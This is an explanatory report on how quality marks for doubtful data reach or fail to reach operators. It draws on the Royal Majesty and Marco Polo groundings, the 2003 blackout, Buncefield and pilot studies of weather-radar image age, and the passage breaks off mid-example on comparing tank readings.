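Blanking needs extra care because an empty space could mean that the value is bad, that no sensor exists or that the screen has not finished loading. For data-entry forms, the NRC suggests a special symbol to distinguish an empty entry from one that contains only spaces. A row of dashes could similarly mark a missing tank level.

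Flashing and sound attract attention, so the NRC limits their use. It reserves flashing for items that need urgent attention, and recommends that only a small area flash at a time. If an operator has to read the item, a marker beside it should flash instead of the text. Sounds should direct people to a visual display, and there should be no more than four if they differ in only one respect, such as pitch. Few stale values would justify flashing or sound, and a beep for each one would be unbearable in a grid-control room with hundreds of old readings after a communications failure.

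### One colour for four conditions

Oracle's *SCADA Data Quality Codes and Colors* describes a simple color scheme that can hide information an operator needs. The scheme is for Feeder Load Management, a program that monitors the load on feeders, the lines that carry power from substations towards customers. A data-quality cell has black text on green if it is marked "Valid", and black text on red if it is marked "Suspect", "Invalid", "Load" or "Profile". Oracle's table doesn't define the last two, but they appear to be two kinds of estimate used in place of a live measurement.

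An operator can see from the colour that a value's status is other than valid, but not whether the value is doubtful, unusable or estimated. These call for different responses. An estimate, unlike an invalid value, may be adequate for planning if the operator leaves some margin. Text in the cell may identify the status, but the operator then has to read each cell, so the colour saves little effort.

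Oracle's colour scheme conflicts with a general NRC guideline that the same graphic change should not have more than one interpretation. Under the NRC's advice on shared alarms, one signal can cover several conditions if they all call for the same action. Conditions should not share a signal if the actions differ and the operator can't readily find out which condition applies, or if the conditions are not equally important. By the same reasoning, Oracle's colours would suit a user who only needs to know whether a live, validated measurement exists, but they suit an operator less well when the next step depends on why it is missing.

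Merging the categories can also lead operators to ignore the colour. Suppose a utility has 200 feeders, estimates the load on 40 of them because they have no working measurements, and receives invalid readings from another two. Only two of the 42 red cells on the screen would mark an invalid reading, and the other 40 might stay red for years. An operator who checked each red cell would usually find nothing to fix, and a new invalid reading would add just one more red cell to the dozens already there.

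Red would also signal an urgent alarm under Roessler and Garrison's colour scheme, but a routine estimate is not urgent. Roughly one man in twelve has difficulty telling red from green, so some operators might not easily distinguish a valid cell from the other four.

A better scheme would keep red for invalid values, give suspect values another strong colour and show estimates in a muted one. A letter in each cell would help colour-blind operators and distinguish the two kinds of estimate. The colours would take up no extra space and the letters very little. The utility would still have to teach its operators what "Load" and "Profile" mean.

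## What happened when crews and control rooms relied on bad data?

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Its officers thought it was in a deep-water shipping lane about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) to the east. The satellite receiver that supplied the ship's position had lost its signal the day before and had marked every position it sent since then as unreliable. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US transport accident investigators' report, explains what happened to those marks.

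### How the Royal Majesty lost its position

The ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June for Boston, a voyage of about 41 hours. The navigator had just tested the equipment and found nothing wrong. Half an hour after departure, the satellite position was within a mile of the position from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land.

About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the satellite antenna came loose from its connector. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared permanently at about 13:12.

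The Raytheon receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's current position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The wind was from the east-north-east, and the ship drifted west-south-west by an average of about half a nautical mile an hour. That drift is hard to notice within a four-hour watch, but it came to 17 miles over the 33 hours before the grounding.

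The receiver gave four signs that it had switched:

| Sign | Where it went | Why it had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chirps like a wristwatch alarm, lasting one second in all | The chart room, behind the bridge console | The officers at the console probably could not hear them |
| The letters "SOL" (no satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning), shown continuously | The receiver's own small screen, also in the chart room | The officers read positions from this screen but testified that they did not see the letters |
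| A status bit changed from "valid" to "invalid" | The autopilot | The autopilot's software did not read the bit |
| An electrical switch for an external alarm | Nowhere | The installer had not connected an alarm to it |

The third sign failed because two manufacturers made different assumptions. Under the marine industry's data standard, each device sends a short identifying code, such as "GP" for a satellite receiver. The standard also had codes for the operating mode of a combined receiver, but none for dead reckoning. Raytheon therefore kept "GP" in both satellite and dead-reckoning modes and used the status bit to show when the position was invalid.

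STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a "GP" device would send only satellite positions. Its designers expected a receiver without a signal to leave the position blank, stop transmitting or repeat the same position, and the autopilot would have reacted to any of these. They had some reason to expect blanks, because most message types in the standard had no status field. But the NTSB concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the status bit, because the company claimed compatibility with the standard that contained it.

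Freezing the position when the satellite signal was lost would have been safer than switching to dead reckoning. When investigators tested the receiver without a satellite signal or any heading and speed data, its position froze at the last usable value. A frozen position would have set off the autopilot's alarm, but the dead-reckoned position kept moving at a believable speed along the planned route.

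The autopilot also checked the receiver's position against its own dead-reckoned position and was designed to sound a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log, so both missed the same drift. By the end, both positions were about 31 kilometres from the ship but almost identical to each other, so the alarm never sounded.

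The main console switched from satellite to dead-reckoned positions with no visible change, and its map showed the ship on course. The officers also plotted the position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the chart would match the map even if both were wrong.

### The last evening

The officers also had position data from Loran-C, which was working. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the satellite position at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about a mile. This is hard to believe, because the ship would have been about 14 miles off course by then if it had drifted steadily. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

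At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he took it for the entrance buoy because the display showed the ship on course. The target was probably a different buoy, near the shoals. When the captain asked about the entrance buoy, the chief officer said the ship had passed it but did not mention that he had been unable to confirm it by eye.

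The second officer took over at 20:00. At around 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the shipping lane. The officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing more. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallow water. The ship grounded at 22:25. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

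The depth sounder could have warned the officers as much as 40 minutes earlier. Its alarm normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still set to zero, the usual setting in port. A recorder at the back of the bridge, which took its data from the satellite receiver, had also been logging wrong data for more than a day. It showed courses of 197° and 000° while the ship was steering about 336°.

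### Why the officers and the autopilot failed differently

The officers and the autopilot both relied on a position marked invalid, but for different reasons. The officers overlooked the mark, although it was within their sight every time they plotted a position. They testified that they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen the letters before, during short disturbances in the satellite signal. The autopilot's loud alarm usually sounded during those disturbances too, and the NTSB thought that the officers had come to rely on it.

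The autopilot received the mark but was not programmed to use it. Fatigue and distraction cannot explain that failure, and a clearer status bit would not have prevented it. Larger letters on the receiver might have helped the officers, but the autopilot would still have steered by the same bad positions.

The autopilot's failure also made the officers' task harder. The receiver had marked the fault, but the autopilot's software didn't read the bit, so an officer who stayed at the console had no quality mark to see. If the software had read it, the console could have shown that the position was dead-reckoned.

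### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB made three main recommendations about equipment:

- *Alarms that people have to silence*: position receivers should sound a continuous alarm until someone responds.
- *Comparison of independent receivers*: the bridge system should take positions from several independent receivers, compare them and alert the crew if they disagree.
- *Reading the validity bits*: the bridge system should check incoming positions for failures and invalid data, and tell the crew when it finds any.

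NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the marine electronics association, also asked that the data standard include an explicit way to mark dead-reckoned positions. The investigators wanted better training too, and a formal analysis of how each part of a bridge system could fail and what the effects would be.

The first recommendation addresses the officers' failure and the third addresses the autopilot's. The second, comparing receivers, could help even if both of the others failed, because it doesn't depend on a mark. Near Bermuda, the officers expected Loran-C and the satellite position to agree to within a mile. If the drift was steady and Loran-C was wrong by up to a mile, an alarm set at a 2-mile difference would have sounded within about six hours, leaving more than a day to correct the course. The NTSB said, more cautiously, that the comparison could have revealed the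 error as the ship approached the shoals near Nantucket, and that the accident "may have been avoided".

However, the sources being compared have to be independent. The autopilot's 200-metre check also compared two positions, but it failed because both came from the same instruments. A second satellite receiver on the same loose cable would not have helped either.

### A ferry that had some of these protections

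A similar accident in 2023 shows the limits of alarms and validity checks. The ferry Marco Polo was sailing along the Swedish coast from Trelleborg to Karlshamn with 75 people on board. At 02:00 on 22 October, the date on an outdated satellite receiver jumped back to March 2004. Unlike the Royal Majesty's autopilot, the ferry's electronic chart system and radars rejected the receiver's data, according to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025).

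Alarms sounded repeatedly on several systems for about ten minutes, and the crew acknowledged all of them. The chart system had switched to dead reckoning. After the crew acknowledged its alarm, the main remaining signs of this on its screen were yellow markings and a small "Auto Manual DR" label in a sidebar. One radar also showed the position in red, with "Dead Reckoned" below it.

The alarms had come during a change of watch. The outgoing officer knew the receiver had lost its position, but assumed his replacement also knew this and knew what to do. The new officer thought the fault affected only the other radar. The chart showed the ship drifting two degrees to starboard, while it was really drifting two or three degrees to port. At 17 knots, that four-to-five-degree error adds up to roughly 2.5 to 3 nautical miles in two hours.

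The ferry hit a shoal at 05:13. It shook for about 20 seconds and slowed from 17 knots to 9, but the crew did not realise what had happened and carried on. The master came to the bridge and checked the chart, which showed the ship on its planned route. Eleven minutes later, the ferry ran aground again and stuck fast. An hour after that, a rescue coordinator looked at the ship's tracking signal and told the master that it seemed to be on a shoal. The master replied that the chart showed water 30 metres deep. He accepted that the chart was wrong only after a second call, when the coordinator asked him to check the position on a paper chart.

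The tracking signal was correct because it came from the ship's second satellite receiver, which had worked throughout. The crew could have connected this receiver to the navigation system with a switch at the chart table. After the accident, the company installed receivers that switch automatically. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) suggests that measuring two distances by radar would have been an even simpler way to find the ship's true position.

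The Marco Polo's equipment did much of what the NTSB had asked for. Its software rejected the bad data, and its alarms required a response. But pressing a button shows only that someone heard the alarm, and on this ship it also removed the most visible warning. An alarm that stays prominent until the position is valid again might have worked better, although a crew could get used to that too. When a good second source exists, switching to it automatically avoids the problem because nobody has to interpret the alarm.

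### Alarms that stopped without warning

On both ships, a mark was present. In the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, the system that should have produced the warnings failed, and nothing told the operators. The official investigation is described in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). According to IT World Canada, the company's alarm software normally gave operators visible and audible signals of events on their system. The afternoon went as follows:

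- *13:31*: A generating unit at the Eastlake power plant shuts down.
- *14:14*: The alarm software stops working. The operators receive no notice of this.
- *14:32*: A neighbouring company calls about a line that has briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy has no alarm or log entry for it.
- *15:05 to 15:41*: Three major power lines fail one after another, after touching trees.
- *About 15:42*: The operators begin to realise that their computer system is not working properly.
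- *16:06*: The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnects, which starts the wider collapse.

By 16:11, the blackout had hit Ontario and much of the north-eastern United States. It left 50 million people without power, according to CBC News' *INDEPTH* (2003).

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* notes that one operator had been worried about low voltages since 13:13 and had asked power plants for support. Measurements were still reaching the control centre, so an operator who opened the right page could have found a disconnected line. But with no alarms sounding, the operators had no reason to think they needed to look for one.

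An hour passed between the first of the three line failures and the start of the wider collapse. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that investigators found FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. Working alarms would have given the operators more time to consider this, but they might still have decided against cutting off customers.

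NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, including poor control of trees near power lines, and not to the alarm failure in itself. This is reasonable, since software can always fail and someone has to decide how operators will find out. Later grid standards address this by requiring notice when an alarm system fails.

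### A reading that stopped rising

At Buncefield, the alarms were running but relied on a level gauge that stuck. The tank began filling at about 19:00 on 10 December 2005, at 550 cubic metres an hour, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty filling controls* (2006). The gauge stuck at 03:05 the next morning, the tank was full by about 05:20, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00. At the original flow rate, more than 1,200 cubic metres of petrol entered the tank between 03:05 and 05:20, while the displayed level did not change.

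The tank's three level alarms relied on the same unmarked reading as the supervisors, so they failed too. Similarly, both of the Royal Majesty's position calculations were wrong because they used the same compass and speed log. The tank's high-level switch was independent of the gauge, but it had also failed. According to the trade site BTW Media, this type of switch could stay disabled after a test unless someone fitted a padlock correctly.

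The depot may have had software that could detect the stuck gauge. Europe's Joint Research Centre describes a function that let operators enter whether a tank should be filling or emptying, and could raise an alarm if the level did not change as expected. The investigation data suggested that this function had not been set up correctly for the tank that night. The Competent Authority, however, associates such an alarm with later versions of the gauging system. In both accounts, the supervisors got no warning.

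They had reason to distrust the gauge, which had been sticking nearly once a week since the end of August. Any single reading could have looked normal, but the gauge's history justified marking all its readings as questionable until a repair had proved reliable.

### Mark missed, mark discarded, no mark

These failures fall into three groups, depending on what happened to the mark before it reached the person or program that needed it.

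| Consumer | What the consumer received | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty's officers, reading the satellite receiver | "SOL" and "DR" in small letters | Mark missed |
| Marco Polo's officers | Alarms, then small dead-reckoning labels | Mark missed or misunderstood |
| Royal Majesty's autopilot | An "invalid" status bit | Mark discarded by software |
| FirstEnergy's operators | No alarms, and no notice that the alarm software had stopped | No mark |
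| Buncefield's supervisors | A normal-looking tank level | No mark |

Clearer symbols or better training can help only when the display shows a mark and the operator misses it. If software discards the mark, someone has to change the program, and if there is no mark, only other evidence can reveal the error. Pilots who misjudge the age printed on a weather-radar image would be an example of the first case.

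The same fault can be marked for one person and unmarked for another. On the Royal Majesty, an officer in the chart room could see a mark on the position data, but an officer at the console could not. Investigators therefore have to ask whether a mark existed and what each person could see from where they were.

The two cases without a quality mark also had different faults. The display at Buncefield showed a wrong value, while the main problem in Ohio was that alarms were missing. Operators in Ohio could still have found the failed lines from the measurements. A quality mark on each measurement would not have told FirstEnergy's operators that their alarm software had stopped, so they needed a separate check on the software itself.

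### The cases that investigators never see

Accident reports show that people can overlook a mark, but not how often they do. Suppose satellite receivers on ships fail 1,000 times in a year and one ship runs aground as a result. Crews might have missed the mark 10 times or 500 times, and investigators would still have only one accident to study.

According to the Marco Polo report, a company that examined the ferry's receiver said that several other ships with the same model and software had experienced the same date fault. If their crews noticed it and switched to another source, there was no accident to investigate, so those cases would be missing from accident reports. The Royal Majesty's officers had dealt with earlier disturbances in the satellite signal by changing the autopilot's mode until the signal returned. The warnings had worked in those cases, although the loud alarm may have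 helped more than the small letters.

It is also hard to establish what people noticed. The Royal Majesty's officers all testified that they had not seen "SOL" or "DR" during their watches. That may be true, but an officer who had seen and dismissed the letters would have had good reason not to admit it. The NTSB suggested that the officers had perhaps seen the letters so often that they learned to pay little attention to them. The cruise line dismissed the second officer after the accident, and he was no longer in the United States to answer further questions.

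Investigators' claims about what would have prevented an accident are also judgements that nobody can test on the original event. The NTSB wrote that a continuous alarm would have alerted the Royal Majesty's officers shortly after they left Bermuda. This is plausible because the ship was still close to port and had plenty of time. But the Marco Polo's officers heard their alarms and still ran aground. To estimate how often a mark works, researchers need to give many people the same fault, with and without the mark, and count both those who notice and those who don't.

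## Do pilots take account of the age shown on weather radar images?

Flight simulators make it possible to count how many pilots of small aircraft take account of the age of weather radar images. In the United States, these images come from NEXRAD, the national network of ground-based weather radars. A service provider combines scans from many radars into one picture, called a mosaic, and sends it to the cockpit by radio or satellite. The picture is several minutes old when it arrives and keeps ageing until the next one replaces it, so a storm that appears 10 miles ahead on the screen may be much closer. The data-quality indicator is a small time stamp.

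### An urgent flight with an old picture

In *Use of a Data-Linked Weather Information Display and Effects on Pilot Navigation*, a study for NASA and the US aviation regulator, Yuchnovicz, Novacek and colleagues (2001) asked 25 pilots to fly insulin to a patient at Wallops Island, Virginia, stopping at Richmond on the way for a second drug. The flight lasted about an hour, and cloud hid the view outside for almost all of it. Twelve pilots had only the usual weather sources: a briefing before take-off, then recorded airport reports, weather briefers and air traffic controllers by radio. The other 13 also had a screen with radar images. The study's summary gives 24 pilots, but the team added one in case it had to discard the results of a pilot who had not taken the scenario seriously.

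Each image was seven minutes old when it appeared and 14 minutes old when the next one replaced it. The trainers told the display group this twice, and told them to compare the time stamp with the cockpit clock. The stamp gave a time of day, such as 19:14, so pilots had to subtract it from the current time to find the image's age.

Pilots faced two difficult choices during the flight. Near Richmond, a thunderstorm was moving towards the airport at about 40 knots (74 kilometres an hour). The researchers counted a decision as good if the pilot turned away before the final approach and stayed at least 5 nautical miles (9 kilometres) from the worst weather. On the way to Wallops, a line of storms lay across the direct route, with a tempting gap of 10 to 12 miles between two storm cells that hardly moved. The good decision there was to go around the southern end of the line and stay at least 10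 nautical miles away.

| Good decisions | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| At Richmond | 6 of 12 | 6 of 13 |
| On the way to Wallops | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| At both | 5 of 12 | 2 of 13 |

Only 12 of the 13 pilots with the display flew the second leg. Another table in the study implies that three of them, not two, made good decisions both times, but its headings appear to be swapped.

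### What the pilots did with the time stamp

Most pilots in the display group knew about the delay at the start of the flight. In interviews afterwards, many said they had soon begun to treat the images as live. Others assumed a constant age, usually about ten minutes, instead of calculating it. That shortcut is better than ignoring the delay, since the true age was always within four minutes of ten. But most pilots who tried to allow for the delay still misjudged how far the storm had moved.

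The questionnaires that pilots filled in while still in their seats support the same conclusion. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), the display group gave an average of 4.38 to a statement that the display showed the weather in real time, as it was at that moment, and 2.42 to a statement that they had checked the time stamp very regularly. The first answer is a little ambiguous, because two pilots explained that 7 to 14 minutes was "real time" to them compared with a pre-flight chart that could be hours old. These two remembered that the images were old but judged their age by the standard of a slower product, which is far too loose for a storm moving at 40 knots.

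Pilots also said that working out the image's age every time they looked at the screen would have been too much work. They were flying alone on instruments, and 9 of the 13 with the display rated their overall workload as high, compared with 6 of the 12 without it. Several asked for an indicator whose size or shape changed as the image aged, so they could see the age without calculating it.

The display's second age mark, the time of issue on coded airport weather reports, had even less effect. Most of the pilots did not know how old these reports were, although the trainers had said they might be an hour old. During the flight, the report for Richmond changed to show much worse visibility and cloud. Only one pilot in the display group noticed, and he had already decided to leave.

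Pilots' answers to one question suggest that the delay affected where they thought the storm was. The questionnaire asked how far the storm had been from Richmond's airport when they arrived. All 12 pilots without the display correctly placed it near or right over the airport. Three of the 13 with the display placed it about 5 or 10 miles to the north-west. A storm moving at 40 knots covers 4.7 nautical miles in seven minutes and 9.3 in 14, so pilots who mistook an old image for a live one would make errors of roughly this size. But only three pilots gave such answers, and they could have just judged the distance poorly.

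### Why the decisions are weaker evidence

The study's main hypothesis was that delayed images might lead to navigation errors. The Richmond choice was designed to test the effect of delay, and the two groups did about equally well there. They differed on the way to Wallops, where the storm cells barely moved and the age of the image mattered much less. That difference is statistically significant, but it is mostly evidence about judging positions and gaps. Pilots without the display could not see a gap, and nearly all of them relied on the controllers for guidance around the weather. Of the 12 pilots with the display, eight used it as their main source of guidance, and six thought they saw a gap they could fly through.

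The display also failed to show the aircraft's own position, so pilots had to work it out from radio beacons and then find it on the weather image. Half of them misjudged their distance from dangerous weather by a factor of two to four, and everyone who got it wrong thought the danger was farther away than it was. The age of the image could have contributed to these errors, but so could pilots' mistakes about their own position, which makes the cause hard to isolate.

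The groups were also small. If the display made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 5 of 12 against 2 of 13, in the same direction, about one time in six. The team chose pilots with unusually high or low combined scores for caution and weather knowledge, and retouched the storm images to make the choices harder. These are sensible ways to expose a hazard, but they make the study a poor guide to how often pilots make mistakes on ordinary flights.

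The evidence about the time stamp itself comes from what pilots said afterwards. The researchers had no eye tracker, so they could not distinguish pilots who never looked at the stamp from those who looked but did not act on it. They also did not compare the same display with and without a stamp, or with different kinds of stamp. The pilots' accounts still deserve some weight, because the pilots had little to gain by admitting that they had ignored something their trainers had explained twice.

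*The Effect of Ownship Information and NexRad Resolution on Pilot Decision Making* (Novacek, Burgess and colleagues, 2001) describes a follow-up study in the same simulator, with the aircraft's position added to the display. According to a later review by Hua, an engineering researcher, some pilots in this study also said they knew the images were old but regarded 14 minutes as real time. If so, the missing position symbol was not the reason pilots in the first study discounted the images' age.

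### Is the age easier to read in another form?

If subtraction puts pilots off, a display could simply state the age. Hua (2014), in *Effect of Age of Radar Information on Pilot's Weather Related Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation, tested this with 21 students. They saw two radar images side by side for up to ten seconds and had to pick the newer one. Each pair used one of three kinds of stamp:

- *Stated age*: a number of minutes, such as "-3mins".
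- *Clock face*: a dial with a red wedge between the minute of the observation and the present minute.
- *Two clock times*: the time of the observation and the current time, for the reader to subtract.

| Stamp | 1–9 minutes old | 10–19 minutes old | 20–29 minutes old | All ages | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age | 96% correct | 94% | about 90% | 93% | 2.0 seconds |
| Clock face | 84% correct | 81% | 59% | 75% | 2.6 seconds |
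| Two clock times | 79% correct | 69% | 75% | 74% | 3.4 seconds |

(The dissertation prints 9.48% for the oldest images with a stated age. This must be a misprint, because the overall average implies about 90%.)

Guessing every time would give 50% accuracy, so the difference in what participants knew is larger than the difference in their accuracy. If participants guessed whenever they did not know the answer, they knew it in about 87% of trials with a stated age, but in only about half of the trials with the other two stamps. With the clock face, accuracy on the oldest images was not much better than guessing, probably because two large wedges look alike.

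The task probably exaggerates how much of a disadvantage clock times would be in a cockpit. Participants had to do two subtractions and then compare the results, while a pilot looking at one image needs only one subtraction. The participants were also not pilots, who use this time format every day.

More importantly, the experiment tested only whether people can read a stamp. The students had nothing else to do and were told to use the stamp. A pilot also has to remember to look at it and work out what the age means for the storm's position. A stated age would remove the subtraction that NASA's pilots complained about, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would then have looked more often or kept farther from the storm.

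Another study that Hua describes suggests that pilots do not always use the age of an image, even when they can read it. In a 2002 evaluation by Latorella and Chamberlain, participants agreed on average that the age of the images was fairly apparent, but half of them did not use it in their decisions. One participant recognised the danger of old images and tried to compensate by looking only at weather close to the aircraft, but this did not work.

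### Can pilots work out where the storm is now?

In *Effects of delayed weather radar images on pilots' spatial awareness*, Hua, Ling and Thomas (2022) showed radar images to 31 student pilots and flight instructors. Each image was labelled as 5, 10 or 20 minutes old, and either an animation or an arrow showed how the storm was moving. Participants clicked where they thought a marked part of the storm was at that moment, then estimated its current distance from the aircraft and its distance 15 minutes later. The details are in Hua's dissertation.

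These pilots took the age into account. On average, they moved the storm forward by 8.7 nautical miles when the image was 5 minutes old, 11.2 at 10 minutes and 17.0 at 20 minutes. They could therefore use an age when the task required it, which makes a failure to understand the stamp a less likely explanation for why NASA's pilots ignored it.

Participants misplaced the storm by an average of about 7 nautical miles when the image was 5 or 10 minutes old, and 11 miles when it was 20 minutes old. They overestimated how far slow storms had moved (10.2 nautical miles instead of 5.8). Hua reports that they underestimated how far storms faster than 50 knots had moved (14.5 nautical miles instead of an average of 19.0).

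The figure of 19.0 nautical miles for fast storms is doubtful, however. According to the experiment's design, these storms should have covered 4 to 5 nautical miles in 5 minutes, 8 to 10 in 10 minutes and 16 to 20 in 20 minutes, an average of about 10.5. If the design figures are right, participants moved fast storms too far as well. The size of the position errors may also be wrong, since it depends on the same true positions.

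A more reliable result is that participants were about 80% confident in their estimates of the storm's present distance, whether the image was 5 or 20 minutes old and whether the storm was slow or fast. A pilot who is equally sure of an estimate from either image has no reason to leave more room around the storm when the image is older.

Unlike the pilots in the NASA study, these participants tended to think the storm was closer to the aircraft than it was. Their display showed the aircraft and a ring of known distance around it, and they did not have to fly at the same time. This difference supports the idea that the missing position symbol caused many of the dangerous distance errors in the NASA study.

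### When the stamp shows the wrong time

In these experiments, the time stamp was accurate. NASA's team, for example, treated the image stamped 19:21 as the weather at 19:21. The age shown on real cockpit displays was less accurate, and in June 2012 the NTSB issued a safety alert about it. According to ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar*, the age on the screen was counted from when the provider made the mosaic image. The radar data in the mosaic was always older, in extreme cases by 15 to 20 minutes.

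When NASA ran its study, each radar took about six minutes to complete a scan, according to Yuchnovicz and colleagues. The provider then collected, processed and merged the scans into a mosaic before giving it a time, so the data were already older than the timestamp. Since the radars do not all finish together, one picture contains data of several ages. *Weather Product Latency Versus Data Age*, a conference presentation on aviation weather, gives the example of a mosaic stamped 20:16 whose scans could be anywhere from 30 seconds to more than 15 minutes old. The picture therefore has no single observation time, and the user usually cannot tell how old a particular part is.

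Suppose a mosaic shows the edge of a storm 12 nautical miles west of an airport and moving straight towards it at 40 knots. The display gives the image's age as one minute.

| True age of the data | Distance moved since the scan | Where the edge is now | When the storm reaches the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, as displayed | 0.7 nautical miles | 11.3 miles west | In 17 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 5.3 nautical miles | 6.7 miles west | In 10 minutes |
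| 21 minutes | 14.0 nautical miles | 2 miles past the airport | 3 minutes ago |

A pilot who reads the stamp and does the arithmetic correctly will expect to have 17 minutes, but in the last row the storm is already over the runway. This is an unmarked fault even though the display shows an age, because nothing on the display shows the extra 20 minutes. Reading the stamp more carefully wouldn't help, and stating the age in minutes, the form Hua's students read best, would make the wrong figure easier to read.

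According to the presentation, users generally understand and allow for the time since a product's official time, but fewer of them consider the age of the data inside it. The first claim seems optimistic, because pilots in the NASA study often failed to allow for a delay even when their trainers had explained it.

### Two fatal accidents

Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* recounts one of the two accidents cited in the NTSB's alert. On 25 March 2010, a medical helicopter crashed near Brownsville, Tennessee, killing the pilot and two flight nurses. The pilot was trying to get back to base ahead of a storm. Hua writes that about halfway through the flight, the cockpit received an image showing severe weather about seven miles from the base. The displayed age was one minute, but the data was about five minutes old, and the weather was reaching the base at about the time the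 image arrived. A storm would have to travel at 84 miles an hour to cover seven miles in five minutes, so either these figures are rough or new storm cells were forming ahead of the old ones.

The second accident happened near Bryan, Texas, on 19 December 2011. A private aircraft flew into a developing rain shower and broke up, killing the pilot and four passengers. According to AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, the last three radar images each probably showed an age of one minute, but the conditions in them were six, seven and almost eight minutes old. Plane & Pilot puts the largest lag behind real-time radar at 8 minutes and 22 seconds. The images would probably have shown the aircraft just clear of the rain.

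Both accidents fit the alert's warning, but neither shows that a pilot ignored the displayed age. That age was wrong by several minutes, and nobody can ask the pilots whether they looked at it. Hua and colleagues suggest that failing to appreciate the delay may have been the major cause of both accidents. That is possible, but a pilot who trusted the displayed age completely could have made the same decisions.

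An accurate age might not have been enough in Texas either. A pilot can estimate how far an existing storm has moved, but not where a new shower has formed since the scan. The manual for the GPS unit that displayed the Texas pilot's radar images warned that the data was not live and that pilots should use it only for long-range planning, not to fly through dangerous weather. Whatever age the display shows, an error of several minutes is tolerable for a pilot who stays 20 miles from a storm but not for one who follows its edge.

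Air Facts, an online magazine for pilots, objected that the alert presented old news as a discovery. Instructors and writers had long told pilots that the stamp gave the age of the picture, not of the weather in it. The NTSB's narrower complaint was that it had found no guidance detailing how large the difference could be. Both can be true, and a pilot who knows only that the data is "older" than the stamp still can't calculate where the storm is. There is also little reason to expect that another warning would be enough, since NASA's pilots heard the exact range twice and stopped using it less than a day later.

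Providers could stamp each mosaic with the time of its oldest scan instead. This would keep pilots from thinking any part of the image was newer than it was, but it would not always make them safer. A pilot planning to pass behind a storm might overestimate how far it had moved and fly into it. A range, such as "3 to 16 minutes old", would be more accurate, but the pilot would have to work out two storm positions instead of one.

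## How well do operators detect a failed sensor, with and without a warning?

An operator can learn that a sensor has failed from a warning or from another reading that conflicts with the sensor's. Researchers have tested both in aircraft, flight simulators and simulated industrial plants, but the experiments are small and hardly any compare the same failure with and without a warning. In the closest comparison, only one pilot in eight noticed a warning light, and pilots with the light took about as long to recognise the failure as those without it.

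### Evidence from nuclear control rooms

The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) reviews research and plant events, and is the basis for many of the agency's guidelines on marking doubtful data. It also analyses how faults in one digital control system would look to operators, but it contains no new experiment. The review uses "degraded" for anything from a minor loss of function to complete failure.

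Much of this work is older than its publication date suggests, and most of the experiments on failed sensors date from 1993 to 2006. *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory report by O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi (2010), already covered the process-control experiments and three of the four groups of display guidelines. The NRC added newer evidence, peer review and a group of guidelines on backup systems. It put the guidelines into its design review handbook in 2020 and published the full study in 2025 to preserve the reasoning behind them.

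One analyst found that 385 event reports from US nuclear plants over five years, starting in 1994, involved digital instruments or controls. That was 8% of all reports. In 2006, a software error at the St. Lucie plant in Florida made the flow of water to the steam generators look slightly lower than it was. The display therefore understated the reactor's power, and an operator who relied on it raised the power above the licensed limit.

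The Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, watched two professional crews handle simulated accidents, such as a ruptured tube in a steam generator. Each crew went through one scenario with working instruments and four in which some readings were missing or wrong. The crews detected the problem in most but not all of these scenarios.

Detection usually began when someone pointed out an odd reading to the whole crew, who then checked it against other instruments. Sometimes an operator opened a valve or did something else that should have changed a reading, and it stayed the same. This is a useful test for a stuck instrument. For example, an operator who doubts a tank gauge can let some petrol out and see whether the reading falls. When crews missed a failure, they were concentrating on the details of a procedure or on parts of the accident that didn't depend on the failed instruments.

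Even when the crews detected bad readings, they were confused at first and needed more time. Instrument failures sometimes led them to the wrong procedure. They also reported less trust in displays with wrong readings than in displays with missing ones. The study had only two crews, too few to estimate a detection rate. The NRC also doesn't report missing and wrong readings separately, although a missing reading should be easier to notice because the gap is itself a warning.

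### When another reading exposes the fault

The crews at Halden relied on comparing instruments, which works only if the readings come from separate sensors. Suppose a petrol tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and only two pipes, one carrying 5 cubic metres a minute in and the other carrying the same amount out. The true level stays constant, but the level gauge starts to drift upwards by 1 centimetre a minute, which would correspond to an extra cubic metre of petrol each minute.

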